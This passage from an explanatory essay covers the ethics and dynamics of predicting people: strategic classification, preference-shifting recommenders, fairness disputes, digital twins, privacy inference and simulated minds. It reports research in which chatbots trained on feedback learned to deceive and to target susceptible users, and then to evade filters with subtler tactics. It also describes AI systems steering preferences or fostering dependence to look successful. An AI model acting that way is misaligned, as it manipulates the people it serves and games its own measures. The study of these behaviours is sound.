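People who know how a model scores them may change what it measures. Computer scientists call this strategic classification, and Perdomo and colleagues show that it is a special case of performative prediction. In their simulation of a bank, applicants lower their risk score by changing features such as the number of credit lines they have open. Changing a feature a lot costs disproportionately more than changing it a little, so each applicant moves it by:

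$$x' = x - \varepsilon\theta$$

Here *x* is the original feature, θ is the weight the bank gives it, and ε is larger when the feature is easier to change. If each credit line adds 0.4 to the score and ε is 5, an applicant closes two credit lines. This lowers the score by 0.8 but doesn't make the applicant more likely to repay.

If everyone does this, the bank can restore its old decisions by moving the cut-off by 0.8. If only some applicants know the formula, the score partly measures who knows it, and the bank will reject some people who are as reliable as those it accepts. A bank could also score applicants on things they can change only by becoming better borrowers, such as whether they pay bills on time. Some attempts to raise the score would then make applicants more reliable.

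*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains that work on strategic classification starts from what people want, whereas performative prediction assumes only that small changes to a rule cause small changes in behaviour. Strategic classification requires more knowledge of people, but it can predict how they will respond to a rule that nobody has tried.

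In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made a similar argument about government policy, now known as the Lucas critique. Economic models of the time relied on patterns in past data, such as a tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation was high. A government might conclude that it could create more jobs by accepting more inflation. But if firms and workers come to expect the higher inflation, they build it into prices and wages, and the extra jobs disappear. The old pattern held only because people had formed their expectations under the old policy.

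A medicine assistant could make the same mistake. When reminders were occasional, its patient took her pills 80% of the time after a reminder and 50% of the time without one. Once she gets a reminder every evening, she may stop trying to remember, and her chance of taking her pills without one may fall to 30%. The measured effect of a reminder then rises from 30 to 50 percentage points, although she is no more likely than before to take a pill after one. An assistant judged by this effect would appear to have improved, when it had only made her dependent on it.

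Lucas's remedy was to model people's goals and expectations, because he thought these change less than the habits they produce. The methods for inferring goals from behaviour are also meant to find what lies behind people's habits, but they can fail for all the reasons that made the tea-drinker's preferences hard to identify.

### Playing against a predictor

Unlike anyone discussed so far, one player in the game of matching pennies has to try to prove the forecast wrong. Each player secretly turns a penny to heads or tails. If the pennies match, the first player wins the other's penny, and if they differ, the second player wins.

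Suppose the first player is an AI that predicts the second player's choice correctly with probability *p*. Its average winnings per round are:

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-1) = 2p - 1$$

An AI that is right 60% of the time wins an average of 0.2 pennies a round, or about 20 pennies in 100 rounds. The person can prevent this by choosing heads or tails with equal probability, independently of earlier rounds. Each prediction then has a 50% chance of being right, so the AI's average winnings are zero however good its model is. But people who try to act randomly tend to switch too often. Someone who switches 60% of the time also loses about 20 pennies in 100 rounds to a program that always bets on a switch, so tossing the coin is safer than trying to choose randomly.

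In a public forecast, the predictor has to reveal its prediction first, which gives the advantage to the person being predicted. Grunberg and Modigliani recognised that nobody can make a correct public forecast about a person determined to falsify it, but they thought such people were unimportant in practice. Harel disagrees, arguing that if officials cap the price of wheat and predict how much farmers will grow, the farmers can deliberately grow less and point to the shortage as proof that the cap is too low. This is plausible but, as Harel admits, hard to verify, because producers who did it would hide it.

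Being predictable harms people when the predictor wants something at their expense. Suppose a shopper would pay up to 100 for a coat that cost the shop 60. If the shop doesn't know her limit, it might charge 80, which leaves her 20 better off, but if it can predict her limit, it can charge 99. She can't defend herself by tossing a coin to decide whether to buy, because she would sometimes have to refuse a coat she wants.

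Being predictable can help people make deals. Suppose a lender can invest 10 in a business, which turns it into 30, and the owner can then either pay back 15 or keep everything. The lender gains on average only if the chance of being repaid is above two thirds. An owner who will predictably repay gets the loan and ends up with 15, while one who will predictably keep the money gets no loan and makes nothing. This is why people sign contracts and protect their reputations. An accurate predictor would help honest owners who can't yet prove their honesty.

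Predictability also helps people coordinate. The two robots that turned into each other's path in Winfield's pedestrian test would have passed smoothly if each had known which way the other would go. Kakade and Foster, in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, showed that a public forecast can provide this knowledge. In their model, all players see the same calibrated forecast of how everyone will play and choose their best response to it. Over time, their play approaches a mixture of Nash equilibria, which are combinations of choices where no player could do better by changing only their own choice.

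A game may have several equilibria, though, and some can be much worse than others. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers who avoid the road they expect to be busy are hermits, and depositors who withdraw their savings because they expect others to are trackers. Hermits tend to undermine a forecast, but trackers can make it come true even if it had no basis. If every depositor believed an AI's forecasts, the AI would be right whether it announced that a sound bank would fail or that it would survive. Publishing such a forecast determines what happens to the bank, so the AI should judge it by its consequences, as it would any other action.

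### Changing people to fit the model

An AI that can influence people can satisfy their preferences better either by improving its service or by changing the preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes formal work from 2022 showing that recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see online, can gain an incentive to shift users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy.

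The incentive appears as soon as preferences can move. Let θ<sub>t</sub> be what a person wants at step *t*, and *a*<sub>t</sub> what the AI does:

$$\max \sum_{t} R(a_t;\theta_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = g(\theta_t, a_t)$$

The function *g* describes how the AI's actions change the person. An AI that plans ahead chooses its actions partly for their effect on θ. The same can happen in an assistance game if the goal the machine is trying to learn can change.

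Suppose a viewer rates documentaries 6 out of 10 and angry political clips 3. If she watches only the clips for three weeks, she acquires a taste for them and rates them 9 from then on. Over ten weeks, her ratings add up to:

| What the AI shows | Ratings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Documentaries | 10 × 6 | 60 |
| Clips | 3 × 3 + 7 × 9 | 72 |

An AI that maximises her total rating shows her the clips, even though nobody has told it to change her taste. By her original standards, ten weeks of clips are worth only 30, and she might have refused the plan if she had seen it in advance.

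An AI rewarded for accuracy has a similar incentive. If the viewer picks documentaries 60% of the time, a program that always predicts documentaries is right 60% of the time. If her habits narrow until she picks them 90% of the time, the program becomes 90% accurate without learning anything new about her. Changing how the program is scored doesn't fully solve this. Statisticians use "strictly proper" scoring rules, which give an honest forecast the best expected score as long as the forecast can't affect the outcome. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* reports that for every such rule, people could react in some way that makes a dishonest forecast score best.

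*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls it "preference laundering" when a system gradually shifts what users want toward its own objectives. The system can then claim to be giving people what they asked for. A detailed model of the user makes this easier because it shows which arguments and emotional appeals will work on that person.

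### Experiments with chatbots

Companies train chatbots partly on people's approval of their replies, which rewards anything that earns approval. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested the effects of this by training chatbots to win good feedback from simulated users. The chatbots reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the chatbots learned to recognise and target those users while behaving properly with everyone else, so the problem would barely have shown up in an average over all users.

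The users in that experiment were simulated, so it showed what the training rewards but not how easily real people give in. Sabour and colleagues later had real people discuss financial and emotional decisions with a chatbot. According to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), chatbots with a hidden objective could steer people towards harmful choices even without being told which manipulative tactics to use. A chatbot given a sales target may therefore manipulate people even if its developer didn't ask it to.

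The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that training on human feedback may reward manipulation, and cites studies in which training a model on whether it had convinced the user made it more persuasive. It also cites an estimate that each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training adds about 1.8 percentage points to persuasiveness. On that estimate, even a hundredfold increase would add less than 4 points, so training a chatbot to persuade may matter more than making it bigger. The report says evidence is limited on how large these effects will become.

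Persuading someone during a conversation also differs from changing what they want for years to come. Someone talked into a bad purchase can regret it the next morning, because they still judge it by the standards they had before. Gradual changes in taste are harder to detect, because the person's standards change along with their choices.

### Limits on influence

The simplest way to stop the AI from cultivating a taste for angry clips is to have it maximise only the current week's rating. It would then choose documentaries, which rate 6 against 3 for the clips. But it would never suggest a language course that is dull for the first month and rewarding afterwards. It could also still change people by accident, because it would not take later side effects into account.

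Judging every plan by the viewer's original tastes also favours documentaries, by 60 to 30. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* objects that a system tied to people's past preferences suits them less and less as they and their society change. Such a system might keep recommending wine to someone who has stopped drinking.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a cap on an AI's influence over a person's preferences. It measures this influence by comparing how the preferences develop with the AI and how they would have developed under some baseline, such as a human tutor in education. δ<sub>max</sub> limits the change in a single step, and *B* limits the total change over a set period. This permits slow change and blocks sudden change, which seems a sensible compromise. But the AI can only estimate the baseline, and with a poor model of the person it could exceed the cap without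 detecting it.

A cap on preference shifts also treats good and bad changes alike. A tutor who teaches a pupil to love mathematics may shift her preferences further than an advertiser could. Small shifts also matter when they all go in the same direction. When *PolicySim* tuned its choice of posts, the average simulated user moved by 0.37 on a scale from −1 to 1. A limit of 0.05 per person would have prevented most of that shift, but moving millions of voters by 0.05 could still decide a close election.

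For programs that only make forecasts, designers can remove the reward for steering people. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* describes a predictor that treats the outcome probabilities as fixed while it chooses its forecast, even though the forecast will affect them. Such a predictor settles on self-confirming forecasts and gains nothing by exaggerating, so the bank in the loan example would forecast 0.75 instead of 0.83. But when several forecasts are self-confirming, the predictor has no way to choose between them, and could settle on the one in which the sound bank fails.

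Another approach is to warn the user. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tests an interface that exposes a chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation, and measures whether the warnings reduce the shift in the user's beliefs. This leaves the decision with the user and doesn't require anyone to define a baseline. But a company that trained its chatbot to avoid triggering the warnings would be doing what the loan applicants did, and the chatbot would learn tactics that the interface doesn't recognise. Williams and colleagues found a similar problem when they used other language models to filter out bad replies during training. The filter helped in some settings, but in others the chatbots learned subtler forms of manipulation.

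## Moral and legal limits on predicting people

Better models would prevent many mistakes, but they would not satisfy someone who objects to the prediction itself or to how others use it. A patient may agree that an assistant predicts her behaviour correctly but still object to it judging her by how other patients behave, or using what it knows to steer her.

### Judging one person by others

In the spring of 1965, the managers of Dewey's, a hamburger restaurant in Philadelphia, told their staff not to serve troublemakers. The staff took this to mean anyone who looked gay. Protesters held a sit-in, and an early gay rights group handed out leaflets about the worth of the individual. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, points out that the complaint would stand even if gay teenagers really had been rowdier than other customers. As an argument, it runs:

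1. We owe it to people to treat them as individuals.
2. Someone who decides how to treat a person by what similar people do is not treating that person as an individual.
3. Such decisions are therefore wrong, even when the forecast behind them is accurate.

This would condemn nearly every model of a person, because they all learn from data about other people. It would also condemn much harmless behaviour. In one of Beeghly's examples, a five-year-old who has lost her mother in a shop expects someone in a uniform to help her. She is judging a stranger by group membership without wronging anyone.

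Evidence that seems specific to one person also depends on generalisations. Liu and Liang (2020) give the example of hearing one person call another "sweetie" and concluding that they are a couple. The conclusion is reasonable only because people who aren't couples seldom talk that way. Similarly, an assistant can use a patient's habit of forgetting her pills on Fridays to predict what she will do next Friday only because people's habits tend to last.

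Defenders of the first premise have therefore looked for a narrower meaning of "individual". According to the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, we treat someone as an individual if we use all the relevant information reasonably available to us, statistical or not. An assistant that judged a patient by her age alone would pass this test if it knew nothing else about her, but fail if it had her full history. Beeghly objects that the test is too easy for ignorant people to pass. A man who grew up in a closed sect and never had access to better information could think the protesters outside Dewey's degenerate and still pass.

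Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, holds that the duty to treat people as individuals is a form of respect for their autonomy and does not forbid generalising. It requires us to give reasonable weight to evidence of how a person has shaped her own life, and not to belittle her capacity to choose. Beeghly illustrates the second condition with a prediction that a woman at a party will pick up a baby. Someone who predicts this because they think biology leaves her no choice disparages her agency, whereas someone who predicts it because women often do so leaves open that she won't. By that standard, a model that gives a probability of 0.8 is compatible with respect, provided that its users remember that the person may act otherwise.

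Munch and Knudsen reply in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups* that we can violate people's autonomy without ignoring their individuality, for instance by locking them up. They think the duty is to attend to people as agents, which means looking for evidence of what they believe, want and intend. When people act together as an organised group, it also means recognising the group's agency.

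All these accounts permit generalising, but they require a decision-maker to look for evidence about the individual when it is available and to let it change the forecast. This can intrude on people's privacy, because treating someone more individually usually requires finding out more about them. A patient might prefer an assistant that guesses from her age to one that reads her email.

### Bare statistics in court

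Courts are reluctant to rely on group statistics. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen posed the standard puzzle in 1977. Only 499 of the 1,000 spectators at a rodeo paid, and the organisers sue one spectator with no other evidence about him. The probability that he got in without paying is 0.501. A civil case requires only that a claim be more likely than not, yet most people think the spectator should win.

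Schauer (2021) argues in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification* that the puzzle gets the law backwards. A court starts with a particular act, such as climbing the fence at a particular moment, and asks whether the defendant did it. Without other evidence, the chance that this spectator made any particular one of the 501 illegal entries is 1 in 1,000.

That answer doesn't cover every case. In a puzzle drawn from a 1945 Massachusetts decision, a bus causes an accident, and the only evidence of who owned the bus is that one company ran most of the buses on the route. The act is clear, but people still hesitate to hold the company liable. Schauer also doubts that the law should always insist on a specific act. A driver who covers 130 miles in 105 minutes must have broken a 65 mph limit somewhere, and Schauer suspects that most people would accept a prosecution even though nobody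 can say where the driver was speeding.

Many of us would accept that Alex is guilty on the word of a witness who is right 80% of the time, but not because 80% of some group he belongs to are guilty. In *Explaining the Justificatory Asymmetry between Statistical & Individualized Evidence*, Bolinger suggests a different explanation for this, which is that how much support we need before taking something as true plausibly depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. On this view, our reluctance to rely on the group statistic need not reveal a deep defect in statistics.

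Refusing to rely on statistics can also be unjust. Ross, in *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, considers lawsuits over pharmaceutical and industrial negligence in which any of several companies could have caused the harm and no evidence shows which one did. If the court holds none of them liable, the injured person gets nothing. Ross concludes that courts should sometimes assign civil liability based on statistics alone.

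Forecasts of crime are harder to defend than any of these cases. A judge who detains a defendant because similar people often reoffend cannot point to a specific act, and the defendant cannot prove that he won't reoffend. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, describes such detention as a form of "precrime" and reports the objection that it undermines the state's commitment to treating people as responsible agents. Ross's point has a counterpart here, since releasing everyone would leave some future victims unprotected. But the objection is to detention, and courts can respond to forecasts in other ways. If a model predicts that a defendant will miss a court date, the court can send him a reminder without depriving him of anything.

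### A right to be the exception

The US Supreme Court has limited the use of general rules to decide the most severe punishments. In 1976 it struck down mandatory death sentences because they did not allow consideration of the offender's character or the circumstances of the crime. In 2012 it also required individual consideration before a juvenile could be sentenced to life without parole.

In *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, Cen and Raghavan (2022) argue for a similar protection against decisions made with predictive models. Every such model is wrong about somebody, usually through no fault of their own, and nobody can tell in advance who it will be. Cen and Raghavan conclude that decision-makers should not presume that a model fits a particular person. Before using it to inflict harm, they must take care to rule out that the person is an exception, and the greater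 the harm, the more care they must take.

Human judges make mistakes too, but their mistakes vary more. Suppose each of ten employers wrongly rejects a good applicant 20% of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that all ten reject her is about one in ten million. If all ten use the same program with the same error rate, they all get the same result, so the chance is one in five.

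Cen and Raghavan propose judging a decision by three factors:

- individualisation, or how much of the person's situation the model takes into account;
- uncertainty, including the part that no further information could remove;
- harm, which sets how much of the other two the decision requires.

More detail about a person doesn't always improve a prediction. A program that compares a patient with similar past patients will find fewer of them if it must also match her height and weight in every year of her life. Some uncertainty would remain whatever the program knew. Cen and Raghavan imagine deciding at birth whether to confine a child for life because of a predicted murder. Confinement would be indefensible even if the model used every fact available that day.

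An expected-value calculation can reproduce part of this. If detaining a harmless person is nine times as bad as releasing a dangerous one, the calculation favours detention only when the probability of danger exceeds 90%. But the calculation takes the model's estimate of that probability as given, whereas the proposed right obliges somebody to ask whether the estimate holds for this defendant. The right also allows a defendant who is refused bail to complain that nobody considered whether the model applied to him. He may be able to show this, even though he can never prove that he would have come to court and so can't show that the model was wrong.

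The right to be an exception is less useful when both options could do serious harm. Cen and Raghavan advise choosing the less harmful option when uncertainty is high. But if a model suggests that a child is in danger, investigating may harm an innocent family, and doing nothing may leave the child with an abuser. Presuming that the family is an exception protects the parents but increases the risk to the child.

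### The case against predictive optimisation

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) go further and challenge predictive optimisation as a whole, which they define as using machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and then basing a decision about that individual on the prediction. They identified 47 apparent examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and studied eight in detail, including tools for setting bail, investigating families and screening job applicants.

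They argue that developers justify these systems as accurate, fair and efficient, but that seven recurring flaws undermine all three claims, and better engineering can't easily remove the flaws. They conclude that we should treat each system as illegitimate until its developer shows how it avoids them.

Several of the flaws are already familiar, such as people gaming the model and predictions that don't reveal what an intervention would achieve. Another is that a model often predicts something easier to measure than what the decision-maker cares about. Optum's ImpactPro chose patients for extra care by predicting their healthcare costs. Someone who is very ill but has poor access to doctors costs little, so the program can rate that person as healthy. Wang and colleagues also describe a sepsis detection tool sold by the healthcare company Epic. Epic said that, given one patient with sepsis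 and one without, the tool would rank the patient with sepsis higher 76% to 83% of the time. An independent study in 2021 found 63%, while guessing would score 50%.

The most serious reply is that the alternatives are also bad. Officials often base eligibility rules on a few crude categories and never test whether the rules work. Human judgement is costly and inconsistent, and its prejudices can be harder to detect than those of a program. Wang and colleagues answer that rules need not be crude, because simple formulas that a person can work out by hand are about as accurate as machine learning on a range of tasks.

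They illustrate the remaining difference with a fictional US state that replaces its minimum driving age with a prediction of each applicant's accident risk. Accidents fall at first. But neighbourhood and wealth predict risk, so families move house to improve their children's scores. Teenagers who fail can't find out why, and their classmates bully them. Families also can't plan, because they don't know when a child will qualify.

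An age limit also generalises about individuals, and less accurately than a predictive model, but everyone knows when it will stop applying to them. Courts provide similar predictability. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) note in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that courts follow precedent so that people can write contracts knowing how a court will treat them. An AI that maximised accuracy would give up this predictability because its objective would place no value on it.

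A general presumption against prediction still seems too one-sided. If a hospital must prove that its model is harmless but can keep using an untested rule, patients may be worse off. It would be fairer to ask for evidence about whichever method the hospital uses, and for more evidence when a decision can take away someone's liberty or income. The medicine assistant meets the definition of predictive optimisation every time it decides whether to send a reminder, but a patient who dislikes its decisions can switch it off.

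In 2013 the Dutch government deployed an algorithm to detect welfare fraud. According to Wang and colleagues, it led to false accusations against 30,000 parents and to debts of hundreds of thousands of euros. Many of the decisions relied on incorrect data, and the parents had no way to contest them. The prime minister and his cabinet eventually resigned over the scandal.

Officials could have checked the fraud accusations against documents before demanding money, because fraud, unlike a future crime, has either happened or not. Narayanan, one of Wang's co-authors, counts this among the many cases where the main fault was the lack of explanation and appeal. A proper appeal takes time and staff, which reduces the savings that made the system attractive.

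An appeal also requires someone who can be held responsible for the decision. Luo and colleagues point out that US law on equal protection and discriminatory effects depends on tracing a decision to an identifiable actor. When an agency relies on a simulation without disclosing its design choices, the people affected may have nothing to challenge in court.

*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that we must ask whether a system should have power over people before asking whether it uses that power fairly, because discussing fairness first tacitly accepts the decision-maker's authority. Even if a model could predict perfectly which tenants will fall behind on the rent, a landlord might still have no right to read their messages to run it.

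### Who bears the errors

Models fit some people better than others. Digital twins, for example, were more accurate for people with higher incomes and moderate views. The simplest objection is that nobody should face a greater risk of a harmful mistake because of the group they belong to. But a model can be fair under one way of counting mistakes and unfair under another.

The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program flagged Black people as high-risk nearly twice as often as White people. Yet its scores were calibrated for both groups, so a given score corresponded to about the same rate of reoffending in each.

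Both findings can be true. Suppose a program assesses 100 people in each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high-risk | 50 | 25 |
| Flagged, then rearrested | 30 | 15 |
| Not flagged, then rearrested | 10 | 15 |
| Wrongly flagged, among those not rearrested | 20 of 60 (33%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| Missed, among those rearrested | 10 of 40 (25%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

Suppose a program flags people who are likely to be rearrested. It is calibrated, meaning that a flag implies the same risk in either group: 60% of flagged people and 20% of unflagged people are rearrested in both group A and group B. But among people who are not rearrested, members of group A are more than twice as likely to have been flagged as members of group B. This happens because 40% of group A and 30% of group B are rearrested overall. When these rates differ and predictions are imperfect, no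 calibrated program can have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in both groups.

Which group is harmed more depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. If they are detained, group A bears more of the wrongful harm. If they are offered help, group B loses more, because the program misses half of the people in that group who needed it. A designer therefore needs to know what the decision-maker will do with the forecast before choosing which errors to equalise. The designer also needs to know what the records measure. If the police watch group A more closely, some of the gap in rearrests is due to where they patrol.

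Narayanan thinks the focus on comparing groups has drawn attention away from other wrongs. Even if ProPublica had found no disparity, detaining people for crimes they had not committed would still have needed a defence. Companies often audit their hiring software for bias without independent evidence that it can identify good workers, and a program that picked candidates at random could pass such an audit. One program gave a candidate a much higher score when investigators digitally added a bookshelf to the background of a video interview. Employers also tend to use these tools for low-paid jobs in shops and call centres, so the indignity of being judged by them falls mainly on poorer applicants. Comparing applicants for the same job would not detect that.

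Equal accuracy is still worth pursuing. A company that models a minority badly can improve by collecting more information about people in that minority, but they may have good reasons not to want that. The company can also equalise its errors by making the model worse for everyone else, but that helps nobody.

### Copies of named people

McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022) coined the term "mimetic models" for models that imitate a specific person's behaviour in new situations. The idea grew out of their work training programs to predict the moves of individual chess players. *Mimetic Models* explains that even a chess program of this kind could harm the player it imitates, because opponents could practise against it.

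Researchers also made a chatbot of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, with his permission. Participants saw his real answer to each question alongside four from the chatbot and tried to pick out his. On average they got 1.2 questions out of 5 right, where guessing would get 1, and experts on his work got about half right. The researchers trained the chatbot on his published writings, so anyone could do the same with another author's work without asking.

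A copy of a person can harm that person even if it deceives nobody. McIlroy-Young imagines a company that has copies of its tutors answer emails when the tutors are busy. The tutor's reputation suffers if the copy writes badly, and customers will start to judge the tutor against the copy if it writes better.

The consent of the person copied is not enough, because the most revealing records of a person are often private conversations, which have at least two authors. When a woman trains an assistant on her messages, for example, it also learns what her sister told her in confidence. *Who are you?* (2026), on AI clones built from private chats, applies the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's principle of contextual integrity. The principle implies that sending a message under the norms of a private chat does not give a company consent to store it, train on it or expose it to different rules of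 legal access.

*AI YOU Town* (2026), by developers of personal digital twins, lists safeguards that any real service would need, including explicit consent, a clear statement that the twin is an AI, and ways for users to correct what it has inferred about them and to delete it. The developers also say that nobody should use the twin to make high-stakes decisions about its user. These measures protect a willing user fairly well, but they do much less for the sister, who may not know that the twin exists, or for the victim of an unauthorised copy, which *Who are you?* describes as the more pressing danger.

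### Inferences about people who shared nothing

A model can also use what other people disclose to reveal what someone has chosen to keep private. *Big Data Privacy in Emerging Market Fintech and Financial Services* (2023) calls this predictive privacy harm, a term from Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz. In 2009, for instance, researchers showed that they could infer a Facebook user's sexual orientation from the user's friends.

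Refusing to share personal data gives little protection against being predicted. Suppose 1,000 customers with a certain pattern of purchases share their medical records with a shop, and 700 of them are pregnant. The shop can then estimate a 70% chance that any other customer with that pattern is pregnant. If one more pregnant customer shares her records, the figure becomes 701 out of 1,001, which is still about 70%, so the shop can infer almost the same about her from her purchases whether or not she shares them.

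Such inferences are becoming more specific. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) used a language model to draw inferences from data on participants' phones. Medical conditions accounted for 8.5% of the inferences and mental health for a further 2.6%. Some were about people who were close to a participant but had not themselves consented. The inferences were sometimes wrong, but often more accurate and more specific than the advertising industry's.

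Inferring something about a person is not wrong in itself. A friend who notices that we have stopped drinking may guess why, and we can't forbid her to think. But a friend normally keeps the guess to herself, and she isn't guessing about a million people to set their insurance premiums. The objection is to collecting data to make such guesses, and to acting on them or passing them on. It applies even when the guess is wrong, because an insurer that mistakenly infers an illness can charge a healthy person more, and she may never learn why.

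Privacy law in the United States, the European Union, China and elsewhere gives special weight to sensitive types of information, such as health. That distinction would be hard to maintain if ordinary data revealed everything sensitive. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) disputes the belief that any fact about a person reveals every other. Digital twins give some reason to doubt it too, since 500 answers about a person often predicted new ones poorly. But an inference can expose some people without working for everyone, so the law has reason to regulate sensitive conclusions as well as sensitive records.

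### When a forecast becomes manipulation

Predicting how someone will react is part of ordinary tact. A doctor who knows that a patient panics at statistics may explain a risk in words. The medicine assistant does something similar if it learns that the patient responds best to a reminder right after dinner, when the pills are within reach, and sends it then.

Suppose it also discovers that, on evenings when she is lonely, she nearly always takes her pill if it mentions her late husband. The message can be true, so the rule against lying doesn't exclude it. It is objectionable because it uses her grief to get her to take the pill, and would work just as well if the pill were useless. The dinner reminder, by contrast, helps her do something she already means to do, for reasons she knows.

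A model of the person makes this kind of influence easier because the would-be persuader can rehearse on it. McIlroy-Young notes that someone with an accurate copy could practise a conversation until they could steer the real person, perhaps into believing something she would not normally accept. Suppose each sales script has a 1% chance of being one that would persuade a particular customer. A salesman who first tests 100 different scripts on a perfect copy of her has a 63% chance of finding one that works. She hears only the script that worked on the copy, so the failed attempts can't make her suspicious.

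Disclosure solves part of this problem. If the assistant explained why it sends reminders after dinner, the patient probably wouldn't mind, and the reminders would keep working. But she might be furious to learn why it mentions her husband, and that message might become less effective. As a rough test, designers can ask whether a message would still work if the person knew why the assistant had chosen it.

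But the explanation has to be specific. She would learn nothing about her husband from a notice that an assistant "personalises its messages". People may also fall for a trick they understand, especially when tired or upset. And an assistant that predicts reactions can predict her reaction to a disclosure, so it could choose the wording that makes her trust it most. Someone who can't manage without the assistant gains little from learning how it influences her, unless she can also tell it to stop.

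The test also catches some influence that people welcome. A smoker might ask an app to use any trick that helps him quit, without telling him which. His request makes the hidden influence acceptable because he made it in advance, for a purpose of his own, and can withdraw it. The patient has made no such request. As with the rule against lying, an AI can apply this limit by first discarding messages that depend on concealment she has not agreed to, then comparing the expected values of the rest.

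### What modellers answer for

The person who builds a model often has no say in its use but still bears some responsibility. In *The Ethics of Computer Modeling and Simulation*, Shults, Wildman and Dignum (2018) ask modellers to examine their work philosophically, scientifically and practically. For the philosophical part, they want modellers to state what they count as good and which ethical theory they use to judge their work. For the scientific part, they ask modellers to consider what research on the evolution of morality shows about the people they model and about their own biases. For the practical part, they ask modellers to be explicit about the values that guide a model's design and to take responsibility for its consequences.

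Wildman applied this to a simulation of groups that demand great sacrifices from their members, such as violent extremists. Each simulated person decides whether to join or leave based on how successful the group's members appear. The groups lasted longest when they demanded great sacrifices and had a charismatic leader who followed his own teachings. The team had hoped to help reduce violence, but it had unintentionally produced a criterion for choosing which leaders to assassinate.

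Whether someone could act on the criterion depends on their ethics. A rule against killing excludes it, while someone who judges actions only by their consequences has to take it seriously. Wildman also found reasons to doubt the result. The model used a single leader to represent the whole group. It left out the other groups that people belong to, which often moderate them, and the personal traumas that drive some of them to violence. These simplifications exaggerated the leader's importance, so a government that used the criterion might kill a leader without stopping the group.

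Being open about values doesn't guarantee that modellers will notice such assumptions. Shults presented a model of how religious belief declines and argued that promoting secularism might be right. Wildman replied that discussing the motives for a project is not enough, because the design itself can favour one side. Dignum warned that correlations in the survey data, such as the one between education and weaker belief, don't prove cause and effect. Colleagues with different views had to raise these points, which is a good reason to have critics review a model before anyone uses it.

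Luo and colleagues describe the same danger in simulations that use language models. A simulated crowd can help planners design an evacuation or help an attacker cause the most harm. A model of how immigrants respond to policy could help improve the services they receive, or help a hostile government find the most effective way to deport them. The forecasts would be the same in both uses, as with the robot that switched from help to sabotage when the programmers added a minus sign.

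Wildman defends continuing this work on the grounds that others will build such models anyway, and less openly. The Prindle Institute's *Computer Simulations and the Ethics of Predicting Human Behavior* replies that this does not absolve the person who builds one. The defence also holds only if publishing adds nothing to what bad actors could do. If they would have needed two years to build the model themselves, publishing it saves them that time. A modeller can reduce that risk by publishing the general finding and its weaknesses while withholding a version that anyone could run on a real group. If the finding alone were enough to cause harm, this wouldn't help, and the modeller would have to consider not publishing.

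### Simulated people

All these objections concern harm to real people. Bostrom has argued that a simulation might itself be a subject of harm if it is detailed enough. Three premises lead to that conclusion:

1. Anything that can suffer matters morally for its own sake.
2. If two beings function in the same way and have the same conscious experience, they have the same moral status, whatever they are made of.
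3. A sufficiently detailed simulation of a person would function as that person does and have the same kind of experience.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky defend the second premise by comparing its denial to racism, because whether a being is made of silicon or carbon seems no more relevant to its moral status than skin colour. They add that being made deliberately, rather than born, makes no fundamental difference. They say, however, that the second premise does not imply that a computer could be conscious. The third premise assumes that it could, and that running the right program is enough to make it so. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on living tissue can accept the first two premises and reject the conclusion.

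Even on Bostrom's assumptions, most models of people are far too simple to worry about. The noisily rational tea-drinker is a single formula, and the "person" in Winfield's first robot was a point moving in a straight line. Language models are harder to judge. Bostrom and Yudkowsky could write in 2011 that people widely agreed that AI systems of the time had no moral status. A language model playing a frightened patient can now describe her fear convincingly, but it learned to do so from the writing of frightened people, so the description would read the same whether or not the model felt anything. A model's denial of feelings would be equally weak evidence if its makers had trained it to deny them. A model may also be able to predict a person's words without reproducing whatever makes that person conscious.

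Even a small chance that a simulation involves real distress is troubling when an assistant runs many of them. An assistant that tests 1,000 messages on models of 1,000 patients runs a million simulations. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of involving real distress, the expected number of distressed subjects would be 1,000. But nobody knows how to estimate that chance, and different guesses could make the calculation support almost any conclusion.

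A patient can agree to let a hospital simulate her, but if the simulation had moral status, her consent would not be enough. The simulation would be a second subject, and nobody could ask for its consent before creating it.

Some precautions take so little effort that they make sense even if there is only a very small chance that simulated people can suffer. A designer can use the simplest model that answers the question, and can avoid simulating extreme suffering when an estimate of its probability is enough. An AI choosing between two treatments needs to know how likely each is to cause severe pain, which it can usually estimate from patients' records without simulating anyone in pain. The precautions become burdensome only if accurate forecasts turn out to require simulating a mind in detail. A designer would then have to weigh the benefit to real people against a possible harm to simulated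 ones, without an agreed way to tell whether that harm exists.
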